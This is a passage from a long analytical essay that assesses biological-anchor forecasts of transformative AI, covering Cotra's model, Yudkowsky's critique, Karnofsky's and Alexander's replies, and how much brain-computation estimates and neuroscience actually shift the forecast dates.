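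If anything, the METR results support the anchor that Alexander rejects. Most of a language model's training has a very short effective horizon, yet METR time horizons have grown from seconds to many hours. Based on Cotra's argument for long horizons, one would have expected models to have more trouble with longer tasks.

The evidence isn't clear-cut, because developers now also train models on whole tasks, where feedback comes only at the end. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training works this way, or how long the tasks are. If models need more and more of this kind of training to keep improving, the effective horizon could be hours or days, the medium range that Cotra thought most likely.

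The same confusion affects Alexander's broader verdict. He cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI will need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development, and infers that Cotra's choices of seconds, hours and years may all have been off by at least an order of magnitude. But the team's guess is about the length of task a finished model can do, so it can't replace *H* in Cotra's formula for training compute.

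His claim that the choice of anchors made little difference to the 2020 result is better supported. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date. But the choice matters a good deal if a forecast uses only one anchor. Short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 7 years to cover if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, and about 18 years if it grows by a factor of 2.5.

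### Why start counting in 2020?

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's review, found a problem that earlier critics seem to have overlooked in Cotra's comparisons of human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys or solar panels with leaves. According to his comment, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, these comparisons suggested that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. But most of them had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

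This matters because the model then applies algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards. Someone who had made the same comparisons in 2000 would have got about the same requirement and applied it to the algorithms of 2000. If the requirement then halved every two years, it would have been about a thousand times lower by 2020. Cotra adjusted for inefficiency partly to avoid this problem, but these comparisons can't do that.

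Her final adjustment was only tenfold, partly because of her comparison between AlphaStar and a bee. That comparison depends on how good algorithms were at the time, so it partly addresses the objection. But it is hard to judge whether a StarCraft program is as sophisticated as a bee. The starting year also matters more the faster algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, counting from 2018 instead of 2020 would make the requirement nine times lower.

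## Whether the brain's computation says anything about when AI arrives

Cotra, Davidson and Crox use different growth rates, but all three assume that a forecaster who knows how much computation AI requires can work out roughly when it will arrive. In his December 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argues that estimates based on biology can't be used this way. He thinks the brain's computing power is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive, so measuring it more accurately wouldn't help.

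### Yudkowsky's argument

The essay is a long dialogue with invented versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. Its main argument can be summarized as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Brains and machines use resources so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount AI will need.
2. The computation AI requires depends on how much researchers know about building it, and their knowledge grows through discoveries that nobody can read off a trend.
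3. People have been making forecasts of this kind for decades, and the forecasts haven't worked.
4. So an estimate based on biology shouldn't set the date of AI, or even the middle of a wide range of dates.

On the first premise, Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks the argument from computation is just as bad, and that it sounds better only because we know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation. We can see that the energy comparison is useless because we know that neurons use energy to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors. He sees no reason to expect brains and future AI systems to be more alike in how they use computation than in how they use energy.

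Today's language models give this premise some support. They seem to use much less computation than a brain when they run, and much more when they are trained. The comparison isn't exact, because they can't do everything a person can.

The second premise is about knowledge. According to Yudkowsky, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computation AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only of computing power. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could predict the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

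More computing power doesn't always help people who lack the right method. The winning entry in the 2007 Netflix Prize, a machine-learning contest, combined 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explains that the team used many models instead of one large one because there was then no standard way to get better results by putting much more computation into a model.

Cotra's forecast assumes that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky tested this rate against the past and thought it implied that someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched professional Go players with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. He found this absurd, since researchers in 2006 were just learning to train networks with more than a few layers.

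The third premise is the weakest. Yudkowsky cites "Platt's law", Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, and notes that Cotra's median of about 2050 fits it. He also admits that in 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date. But several of the best-known forecasts have not failed yet, including Kurzweil's for 2029 and, on the fairer reading, Moravec's for about 2028. In the comments, Christiano objected that nobody can say a method doesn't work without comparing it to an alternative. He thought forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well, and that Moravec's view looked more reasonable than Yudkowsky's own view ten years later.

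### Why Yudkowsky expected AI sooner

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's dates were too late. Researchers rarely forget what they have learned, so the computing power needed to build AI by the most efficient known method can only fall, and they have strong reasons to look for methods that need less. He thought that if current methods would take thirty years to produce AI, researchers could use that time to find a better one.

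He was confident that a machine could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a moment of perception can't involve more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast computer can do a thousand simultaneous operations one after another, but a slow parallel machine generally can't do a thousand sequential operations at once. So some tasks that take the brain a lot of computation should take a fast computer much less.

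For readers who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested thinking of the computation needed for AI as falling over time from one anchor, the computation used by evolution, towards another, the computation of a single brain. In 1960, somebody with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to produce AI than to rerun evolution. By 2020, gradient descent had reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and more knowledge should reduce it further. He didn't put much trust in this argument, because he thought both anchors were bad.

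Yudkowsky's invented Open Philanthropy then raises a good objection. If current methods might never produce AI, it could arrive later than Cotra forecast, so he can't be sure her dates are too late. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this. He argues that we can learn very little about the date from the biological estimate, and he separately believes that Cotra's dates are too late. Someone can therefore accept his main argument without expecting AI any sooner. Alexander, in *Biological Anchors*, adds that Moravec's mistake was to expect AI too early, and that the move to deep learning made AI take more computation than Moravec had imagined. A new method could raise the requirement again.

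Yudkowsky is more convincing when he argues that uncertainty alone is no reason to choose a later date. Someone who spreads their probability so widely that the median is 50,000 years away gives AI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. That is a very confident claim, though such a wide spread may sound modest.

### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that Cotra's method estimates when developers could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, without assuming that they will. If they find a cheaper way first, AI arrives sooner. On this reading, the method gives a soft upper bound, a date by which AI will probably have arrived, rather than a prediction of the exact year.

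He also explained why he took computation more seriously than energy use. He would be interested in a forecast based on energy if AI improved systematically as it used more energy, if machines had begun to recognise speech and images when their energy use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and if insect-like abilities had appeared at roughly insect-like levels of energy use. He thought the evidence showed these patterns for computation. He also thought engineers had a better chance of matching the brain's software than its energy efficiency.

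This is a good answer to the objection that the two arguments are equally bad. Scaling laws show that models improve predictably with more computation, but they don't show that AI needs the same amount of computation as the brain. The comparison with insects is meant to show that it does, and that comparison depends on judgements such as whether a StarCraft program is as sophisticated as a bee.

Karnofsky was also less confident than Yudkowsky that researchers would replace deep learning. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and he suspected that researchers had changed methods more often before then because the field was making less progress. He thought a dramatically new approach was possible but saw no reason to count on one by 2040.

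### Does the upper bound hold?

The upper bound can hold even if Yudkowsky's main premises are true. AI can use computation quite differently from a brain and the bound can still be right, as long as the brute-force method would work. Unpredictable discoveries make the bound more likely to hold, because they add ways to build AI with less computation and leave the brute-force method available.

To reject the bound, Yudkowsky has to claim that the compute-intensive method might not work at all, and he does. He suspected that the exact design of the GPT models, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the existing design would probably be enough, given decades of further innovation. They disagree about machine learning, so measuring the brain would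 not settle their disagreement.

So far, the evidence favours Karnofsky. Models have improved far beyond GPT-3, and METR's measurements show no sign that progress stopped near GPT-4. But developers have also changed how they train models, for instance by training them to reason at length before answering, and nobody has trained a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Yudkowsky's exact prediction is therefore untested, although his broader expectation that this approach would soon stall looks wrong.

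An upper bound on computation also doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the date, because a developer might have enough computation but lack the right training data. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply pointed out that GPT-3 benefited from a huge existing supply of text, and that nobody knew what data or simulated environments more general abilities would require. Another commenter answered that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend $1 billion more on producing the data, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. That would help with tasks people know how to demonstrate and check, but it is less clear what the professionals should do if nobody knows which data is missing.

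The bound was never very tight either, since Cotra's model left a 22% chance that nobody could afford transformative AI this century.

### Did anyone use the median as a bound?

Cotra discussed the argument that her dates should be upper bounds. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, she expected her model to be too pessimistic about the distant future, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different way to build AI by 2075. But she thought it was too optimistic about the next few years, because developers might have enough computation before they had the data or had made their systems robust. After weighing both, she called the result a "rough central estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive.

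In her own forecast, she also treated the model's median as a central estimate. She gave a 50% chance by 2050, almost the same as the model's. If she had treated the model's median as an upper bound, her own median should have been noticeably earlier.

Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, later than the model's median of about 2052. He explained that he and Cotra tended to make their estimates more conservative because the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts something so extraordinary. That caution may be reasonable, but a later date is hard to reconcile with the claim that 2052 is a soft upper bound.

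Karnofsky was right that the method can set a bound, and that Cotra had considered paths other than brute force. But Yudkowsky was objecting to Cotra's use of 2050 as the middle of the forecast.

A commenter on the reply questioned the conservative adjustment for a different reason. The commenter argued that when people are deciding what to do, the burden of proof should probably fall on those who want to wait, because preparing for AI too early is better than being caught unprepared.

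### Do new ideas follow computing power?

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander compares Cotra's forecast to one by an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist decides that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, which he takes to be 350 kilometres across (it is actually about ten times as wide). The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long, and ships were doubling in length about every 18 years. At that rate, they would reach 350 kilometres after just under 11 doublings, in 2052. Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to get that year.

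The scientist's mistake is to project size when he should ask how rockets work. Alexander himself replies that computation and understanding can partly replace each other. Somebody who knew almost nothing about intelligence could, in principle, use an enormous amount of computation to rerun evolution, and most research consists of finding ways to get the same result with less computation. The analogy also fails because longer ships don't get any closer to space, whereas AI systems have become steadily more capable as developers used more computation.

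In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman gave a historical reason to focus on computation. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the amount of human research had grown by only a few. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments and discover methods that work only at large scale. He thought hardware accounted for most of the progress, if the software advances it made possible were included.

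Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that older methods could match newer ones with any reasonable amount of extra computation, and asked whether a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, could ever compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range within which more computation helps. Beyond that range it improves very little, and researchers need a new algorithm to make further progress. If they usually find one soon after the computing power for it becomes available, the trend in computation can still predict progress.

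Christiano's figures for chess show why both sides can find support in history. He compared Fritz, which won the computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have let a team win in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, which makes hardware look much more important. But if the goal is to match the chess programs of 2015, software looks much more important, because the old algorithms basically can't reach that level with any amount of computation.

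The second comparison is more relevant to forecasting, because Cotra asked how much computation 2020's methods would need to do something nobody had yet done. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's doubt that such a number means much. On Xu's account, the forecast date could still hold, but only if new algorithms keep arriving on time. Kosoy found it suspicious that performance should follow one smooth curve across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that even if it does, we can't tell from the curve which biological quantity marks the right place on it.

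### Keeping the model without the brain

Cannell disputed Yudkowsky's first premise in the comments on Karnofsky's reply. He argued that human research isn't independent of biology, because researchers know about the brain and deep learning partly came from reverse-engineering it. The pseudonymous commenter adamShimi replied that evolution and human researchers search so differently that forecasters must first show that the amount of computation one needs is evidence of how much the other needs. A shared idea, such as using networks of simple units, doesn't show that the two need similar amounts.

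Cannell accepted some of Yudkowsky's criticism. He thought Cotra had spread her probability over many anchors, most of which had little basis in engineering. He also thought she gave too much weight to scaling up existing models, when the most important advances change how quickly performance improves with computation.

Kokotajlo proposed keeping Cotra's framework but replacing the anchors. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he said he entered his own probabilities for how much computation AI would need, using the biological figures as only one of his sources. He could then add other complications, such as a shortage of data or the chance of a major new method. In reply, adamShimi said that this did not solve the hardest problem, because Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody knows how much computation AI needs.

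But a forecaster can try to estimate that amount from AI's own record. Crox did this by starting from the share of research tasks that existing systems could automate and scaling up. His 2.5% was a guess, but better tests of AI could improve it, and it doesn't depend on the number of synapses in a brain or the average firing rate of neurons.

### Was the answer chosen in advance?

Yudkowsky joked that Cotra's model must have some adjustable inputs for its forecast to come out at exactly thirty years. Alexander raised the same worry in *Biological Anchors*, that people settle on a date that sounds reasonable and then, perhaps without noticing, choose inputs that produce it. Cotra's estimates of training compute differed by many orders of magnitude, yet four of her six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a similar median, 2052, and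 a survey of AI experts had given 2062.

Some evidence supports this. Many of Cotra's inputs were matters of judgement, and Karnofsky said he preferred conservative dates. Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than the best available estimate, which made her forecast later. When she revised that forecast by ten years in 2022, little of the change came from new events.

The clustering around 2050 is weaker evidence than it looks, because exponential growth turns large differences in computation into fairly small differences in time. The four anchors from the lifetime to the medium horizon span about 6.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, covering that range takes about 16 years, ignoring limits on spending and progress. Someone who chose the four anchors honestly would therefore still get similar dates.

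Platt's law doesn't fit past forecasts very closely either. Matthew Barnett reported under Karnofsky's reply that a line he fitted to the predictions AI Impacts had collected would have put Cotra's date more than thirty years away. When he left out predictions of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the median forecast was 25 years away.

A forecast date can also slip without any social pressure. Schneider-Joseph argued, in the comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that comparisons between machines and nature give much the same compute requirement in any decade. If so, a forecaster who repeats the calculation every year fails to count the past year's algorithmic progress each time. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year and effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5, this delays the date by about three and a half months per year. At the faster rates measured since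 2020, the delay is about five and a half months, which could explain up to half of the slippage in Platt's law.

Cotra had few sources for her estimate of algorithmic progress, the most damaging input. Besides the study of image classifiers, she knew of only one systematic attempt to measure such progress, according to the passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, and it mostly predated the deep learning boom and did not focus on machine learning. Even without her adjustment, her figure would have been far too low.

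None of this rules out unconscious tuning, and it's hard to imagine evidence that would. But suspecting it doesn't help a forecaster decide which input to change, the way measuring algorithmic progress did.

### The dispute in 2026

In his 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was largely sound and that one badly wrong input, her estimate of algorithmic progress, ruined the forecast. He thinks AI progress since 2020 has been smooth and measurable, as she expected.

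Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the problem was the method. Averaging several estimates is useful when they are independent attempts to measure the same thing, since their errors partly cancel. It can also work when a forecaster has a sensible list of possibilities and doesn't know which is right. But if the process that produces the list has no connection to reality, averaging the results doesn't fix that. The defenders see the evolution anchor, in which nearly all the computation comes from tiny worms, as a sign that the process had gone wrong.

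If a forecaster multiplies five numbers, and each is independently too high or too low by a factor of about two, some of the errors cancel and the result will typically be off by a factor of about five. That is a small error for a forecast that covers ten orders of magnitude. But the errors cancel only if they are independent. Cotra's six anchors all assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than they did, so all six gave dates that were too late, and adding more anchors of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

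Alexander answers the complaint about worms by saying that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This shows that the strange anchors barely distorted the median, but not that the medium-horizon anchor in the middle is right.

Whether a new paradigm has arrived depends on how large a change counts as one. Yudkowsky thought that by 2040 developers would probably reach AI through a method that nobody in 2021 knew how to use. As Alexander says, nothing like that has happened. Developers still train large neural networks by gradient descent, and their models still improve as effective compute grows.

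But Yudkowsky also said that a much smaller change would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it made the required computation halve more often than every two years. His example was better mixture-of-experts models, which he considered part of deep learning and didn't expect to succeed. Such models are now common. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the required computation halves about every seven and a half months, so Yudkowsky was right by this standard, although the improvement seems to have come from a series of advances within deep learning.

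Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would use computation in ways Cotra hadn't imagined, and his defenders count these models in his favour because they use much more computation when they run, which her model of training compute didn't cover. Alexander considers them a change in one trend, too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander's view seems closer to the truth, because these models are still large networks trained by gradient descent, and Davidson's 2023 version of the method already allowed extra computation when a model runs to make up for less training.

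Alexander also gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that 2050 was too late a forecast for AI. If deep learning could produce AI fairly quickly, AI would arrive before 2050, and if it couldn't, researchers would probably find something better before then. Alexander thinks the first possibility has come true, but it is too early to conclude that, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Deep learning could still stall, and we can't infer much from the record since 2020 about how fast researchers would find a replacement.

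The record does fit Yudkowsky's second premise well, that forecasters could graph computing power but had no good way to graph knowledge. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low. However, Epoch AI has since roughly measured that progress, so it was easier to graph than Yudkowsky suggested.

Cotra's model also did reasonably well on a test that Yudkowsky proposed. He wrote that a model solid enough to predict the year AI arrives should also make bold predictions about the nearer future. Hers implied an enormous increase in spending on computation, which happened. Yudkowsky deliberately gave no median of his own, saying only that his behaviour suggested one well before 2050. Current expectations have moved in his direction, but his forecast was too vague to test which part of his reasoning was right.

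Neither side can claim much support for its view of the brain, because the forecasts of spending and hardware prices would have turned out the same, and models would have kept improving with more computation, whether the brain performs 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

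## How much neuroscience the forecasts need

Neuroscientists can't yet narrow Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by much. How much this affects a forecast depends on which anchor the forecaster uses and how fast effective compute grows.

In Cotra's neural-network anchors, training compute scales with brain FLOP/s to the power of 1.8, because a larger model takes more computation to run and also needs more data. The four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range therefore become 7.2 orders of magnitude of training compute (4 × 1.8). According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but it has grown 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude) since 2020.

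- 7.2 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 13 years
- 7.2 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 7 years

The table below applies the same calculation to other inputs. It is simple arithmetic that assumes constant growth, not a published estimate.

| Input | Range | Orders of magnitude of training compute | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain FLOP/s, neural-network anchors | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 7.2 | 13 | 7 |
| Brain FLOP/s, lifetime anchor | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 4 | 7 | 4 |
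| Effective horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| Distance from GPT-3 to roughly the medium-horizon anchor | – | 12 | 22 | 12 |

In the last row, the same distance takes 22 years at one growth rate and 12 at the other, a difference of 10 years. So in the neural-network anchors, the dispute about the brain matters about as much as the one about growth, and somewhat less than the one about horizons.

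Even a perfect measurement of brain FLOP/s would leave most of the uncertainty. If errors in the brain estimate and the horizon are independent, their ranges combine to roughly √(7.2² + 9²) ≈ 11.5 orders of magnitude. Eliminating the uncertainty about the brain would reduce this by about a fifth, to 9, while eliminating the uncertainty about horizons would reduce it by more than a third, to 7.2.

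Some questions in neuroscience also affect the forecast far more than others. The difference between 61 and 99 billion neurons moves the forecast date by about eight months at the slower growth rate and four at the faster one. A wrong average firing rate could cause a tenfold error in brain FLOP/s, which would move the date by about three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one.

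### If the brain is much more powerful

The highest estimate from modelling dendrites, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, is probably far too high but useful as an extreme case. The next table starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and shows when training compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor, again assuming constant growth.

| Brain FLOP/s | Medium-horizon anchor, FLOP | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
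|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10³⁰ | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 2060 | 2042 |

If the estimate of the brain's computing power were too low by a factor of a million, AI would arrive 19 years later than forecast at the slower rate and 10 or 11 years later at the faster one. In the lifetime anchor, the delay would be 11 years at the slower rate and 6 at the faster one.

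Constant growth is a generous assumption, though. In Cotra's model, budgets can't grow faster than the economy once they reach 1% of GDP. If the economy then grows by 3% a year, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two years, effective compute grows only about 1.9-fold a year. Carlsmith's range then spans 25 years of growth, or 54 if algorithms also stop improving. The brain's computing power therefore matters most if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the time growth slows.

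We can begin to test the lowest estimates of the brain's computing power against AI's progress so far. If the brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the short-horizon anchor falls from 10³¹ to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Adjusted for algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's rate, the largest training runs have already exceeded that by a factor of about forty. The absence of transformative AI is therefore some evidence against combining such a low estimate with short horizons, but we can't tell from it which of the two assumptions is wrong.

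### Birds and planes

Some arguments need almost no neuroscience, because they use the brain only as proof that a physical object can have human abilities. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to answer people who think AI must be far off because brains are so complex and efficient.

Kokotajlo imagines a debate in the late 1800s. One side says that the key variable is an engine's power relative to its weight, and that somebody will build a flying machine within a few years of engines matching bird muscle. The other side lists everything engineers don't understand about birds, including how they flap, how they steer without crashing, and how they soar for long distances without moving their wings. Kokotajlo guessed that the first side would have been right, then had a research assistant collect data on old engines. Powered flight came at about the time engines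 caught up with bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

Kokotajlo then argues that the brain would look complex even if a much simpler network, ten times its size and trained for ten times as long, could do the same things. A brain that large would use ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult. A childhood ten times as long would give an animal many more chances to be eaten. Natural selection would therefore favor instincts and clever shortcuts, and it was already acting on millions of animals. Some of the complexity may also make people pursue survival and reproduction without making them more capable.

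A critic who points out something the brain has and AI lacks must also argue that transformative AI needs it, and that developers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo thinks critics can make a good argument of this kind about how much data AI needs to learn. An AI that learns to run a company much more slowly than a person does will make many expensive mistakes, and the world may change before it has learned enough. If making networks larger doesn't close the gap, developers need a new method. He finds this argument plausible but doesn't accept it, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that planes needed a bird's energy efficiency.

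Experts on the brain point out large differences between it and artificial neural networks. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks. Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. Today's language models are built on transformers, so this lack of resemblance has not prevented a great deal of progress.

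The analogy with flight has weaknesses. Fusion power is a less encouraging example, because stars show that sustained fusion is possible and physicists have known the key variables for decades, yet nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which may mean it is harder to produce. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* adds that the Wright brothers learned from birds, which they studied, and that they developed simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection and argues that with engines a hundred times more powerful, someone without the Wrights' insights would eventually have succeeded.

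He calls the case of flight weak evidence and says he would like to see a study of other inventions with counterparts in nature. His argument works well against the claim that complexity alone means AI is far off, but it doesn't show that AI will come when computers match the brain's computing power.

That stronger claim does need a number from neuroscience, and the claim's record so far is unclear. The optimist in Kokotajlo's modern debate expects human-level AI within a few years of developers being able to train a brain-sized network for a human lifetime. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the largest training run has used 500 times as much computation as a brain does in 32 years. But if one parameter corresponds to one synapse, the largest networks are still 100 to 10,000 times smaller than a brain. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, so it's hard to say whether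 developers have reached the milestone.

### What a single number can do

The compute anchors need only one number from neuroscience, brain FLOP/s. The other inputs are assumptions about machine learning and economics, which a forecaster can change without abandoning Cotra's model. For example, a commenter on her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, suggests that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck could raise the initial compute requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. The commenter thinks forecasters should adapt the model this way instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods.

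Forecasters can also use the brain's computing power to estimate how much computation a finished AI will need to run, rather than when it will be built. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, does this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He considers an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, after developers have spent a few years making it efficient. He takes Carlsmith's mechanistic method, lowers the maximum to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second, and allows 1 FLOP for each. That gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what a high-end gaming graphics card could perform in 2023. He puts a 75% probability on one gaming PC being enough to run such an AI.

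Byrnes thinks even 10¹⁴ is probably too high, because engineers could write the brain's algorithms directly for a computer chip instead of simulating neurons. He guesses this would reduce the computing power needed by another factor of about 100. He compares it to software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt to copy the console exactly struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact copies had worked well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, though they usually needed changes for particular games.

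A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects in a comment that the graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, where it processes large blocks of numbers together. Spikes in the brain are sparse, with most synapses inactive at any moment, and a chip designed for dense blocks handles this badly. This is a good objection if the AI closely imitates the brain, but a weaker one if engineers can rewrite the algorithm to suit the chip.

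Byrnes's estimate would help a regulator who wanted to know whether dangerous AI could run on ordinary computers. It gives no date, because he assumes somebody has already worked out how to build and train the AI. He also points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models, and he has no good explanation for the difference.

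In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that how close the brain is to the physical limits of computing matters a great deal for AI timelines, because it indicates how much further hardware could improve. This could matter in the long run, but for the next several years, measured chip prices are a more direct guide to the cost of computing than the brain's efficiency.

### The brain's way of learning

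A forecaster who expects engineers to copy the brain's learning algorithm needs a different kind of neuroscience. The important questions are how the brain learns and how long researchers will take to find out.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes considers what would follow if human intelligence came from a learning algorithm very different from deep learning, simple enough for people to understand but not yet discovered. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions, and Cotra largely rejected them. If they are true, Byrnes argues, the discovery could lead to transformative AI in less than ten years, and training it could cost less than $10 million. By "could" he means a probability above about 25%.

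Byrnes's case depends on rejecting Cotra's reasons for raising the lifetime anchor from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. He argues that a machine that learned the way a child does wouldn't need the extra data that existing models need. It also doesn't matter that companies could already have afforded the training, because they couldn't have run an algorithm that nobody had discovered. He says her adjustment for the inefficiency of human inventions is double counting, because Carlsmith's estimate already converts neurons and synapses into the FLOP/s of a human-made computer.

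Byrnes expects the right adjustment to lower the figure instead of raising it. For example, 30 neurons might generate a rhythm by passing activity around a ring. Simulating every neuron and connection would take far more computation than calculating a sine wave with one line of code.

The double-counting objection holds only if the machine uses the brain's algorithm. Developers who keep using current methods still need far more computation than a child does, as training runs exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP show.

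Byrnes also estimated how long the engineering would take. Getting from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters, in 2019 took about seven years. He guessed that a new algorithm would take three to six years, since the chips, money and trained people would already exist. Training could take less than 30 years. AlphaStar's run used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, so 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days at the same rate, if developers could divide the new algorithm among as many chips.

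On these assumptions, the brain's FLOP/s hardly affects the date. At the 2020 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a lifetime of computation costs $10 million if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and $1 billion if it performs 10¹⁷. Large AI companies can afford either. They would have to wait for cheaper hardware only if the figure were extreme, such as 10²¹, which implies $10 trillion. The date depends almost entirely on when somebody discovers the algorithm, which Byrnes doesn't claim to know.

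He doesn't think the discovery requires a complete understanding of the brain. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* explains that engineers would copy the brain's high-level algorithms and ways of organising information, not its spiking neurons. This is a much smaller task than explaining everything the brain does, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain uses anything like gradient descent.

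### How much is built in?

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have neglected what the brain is trained to do. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he describes how Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out a bit like an untrained network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that guide what the learning subsystem learns. Young squirrels pay attention to acorns and human babies to faces, even though their learning subsystems are built in much the same way.

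The evidence for this is suggestive. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory predicts evolution would have built the most specialised machinery. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different parts of the brain region where the flies learn associations. But Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated.

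If human abilities depend on many innate training signals, a lifetime's computation isn't enough by itself. Developers would also have to discover those signals, which evolution took a very long time to produce. Moving from Cotra's lifetime anchor to her genome anchor raises the median requirement from 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which adds about ten years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and five if it grows 10.7-fold. That increase is somewhat larger than the one from moving across Carlsmith's whole range of FLOP/s estimates within the lifetime anchor. So for someone who takes the lifetime anchor seriously, finding out what is innate could matter more than measuring the brain's FLOP/s.

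But an AI may not need most of these signals. As Marblestone told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, language models have learned language without the social instincts that help children learn it. Human text contains much of what those instincts helped people discover. Following Byrnes, Marblestone also thinks a capable AI needs far fewer innate signals than an AI with human-like social instincts and ethics. If so, research on the steering subsystem could be important for making AI safe but of little use for forecasting when it will arrive.

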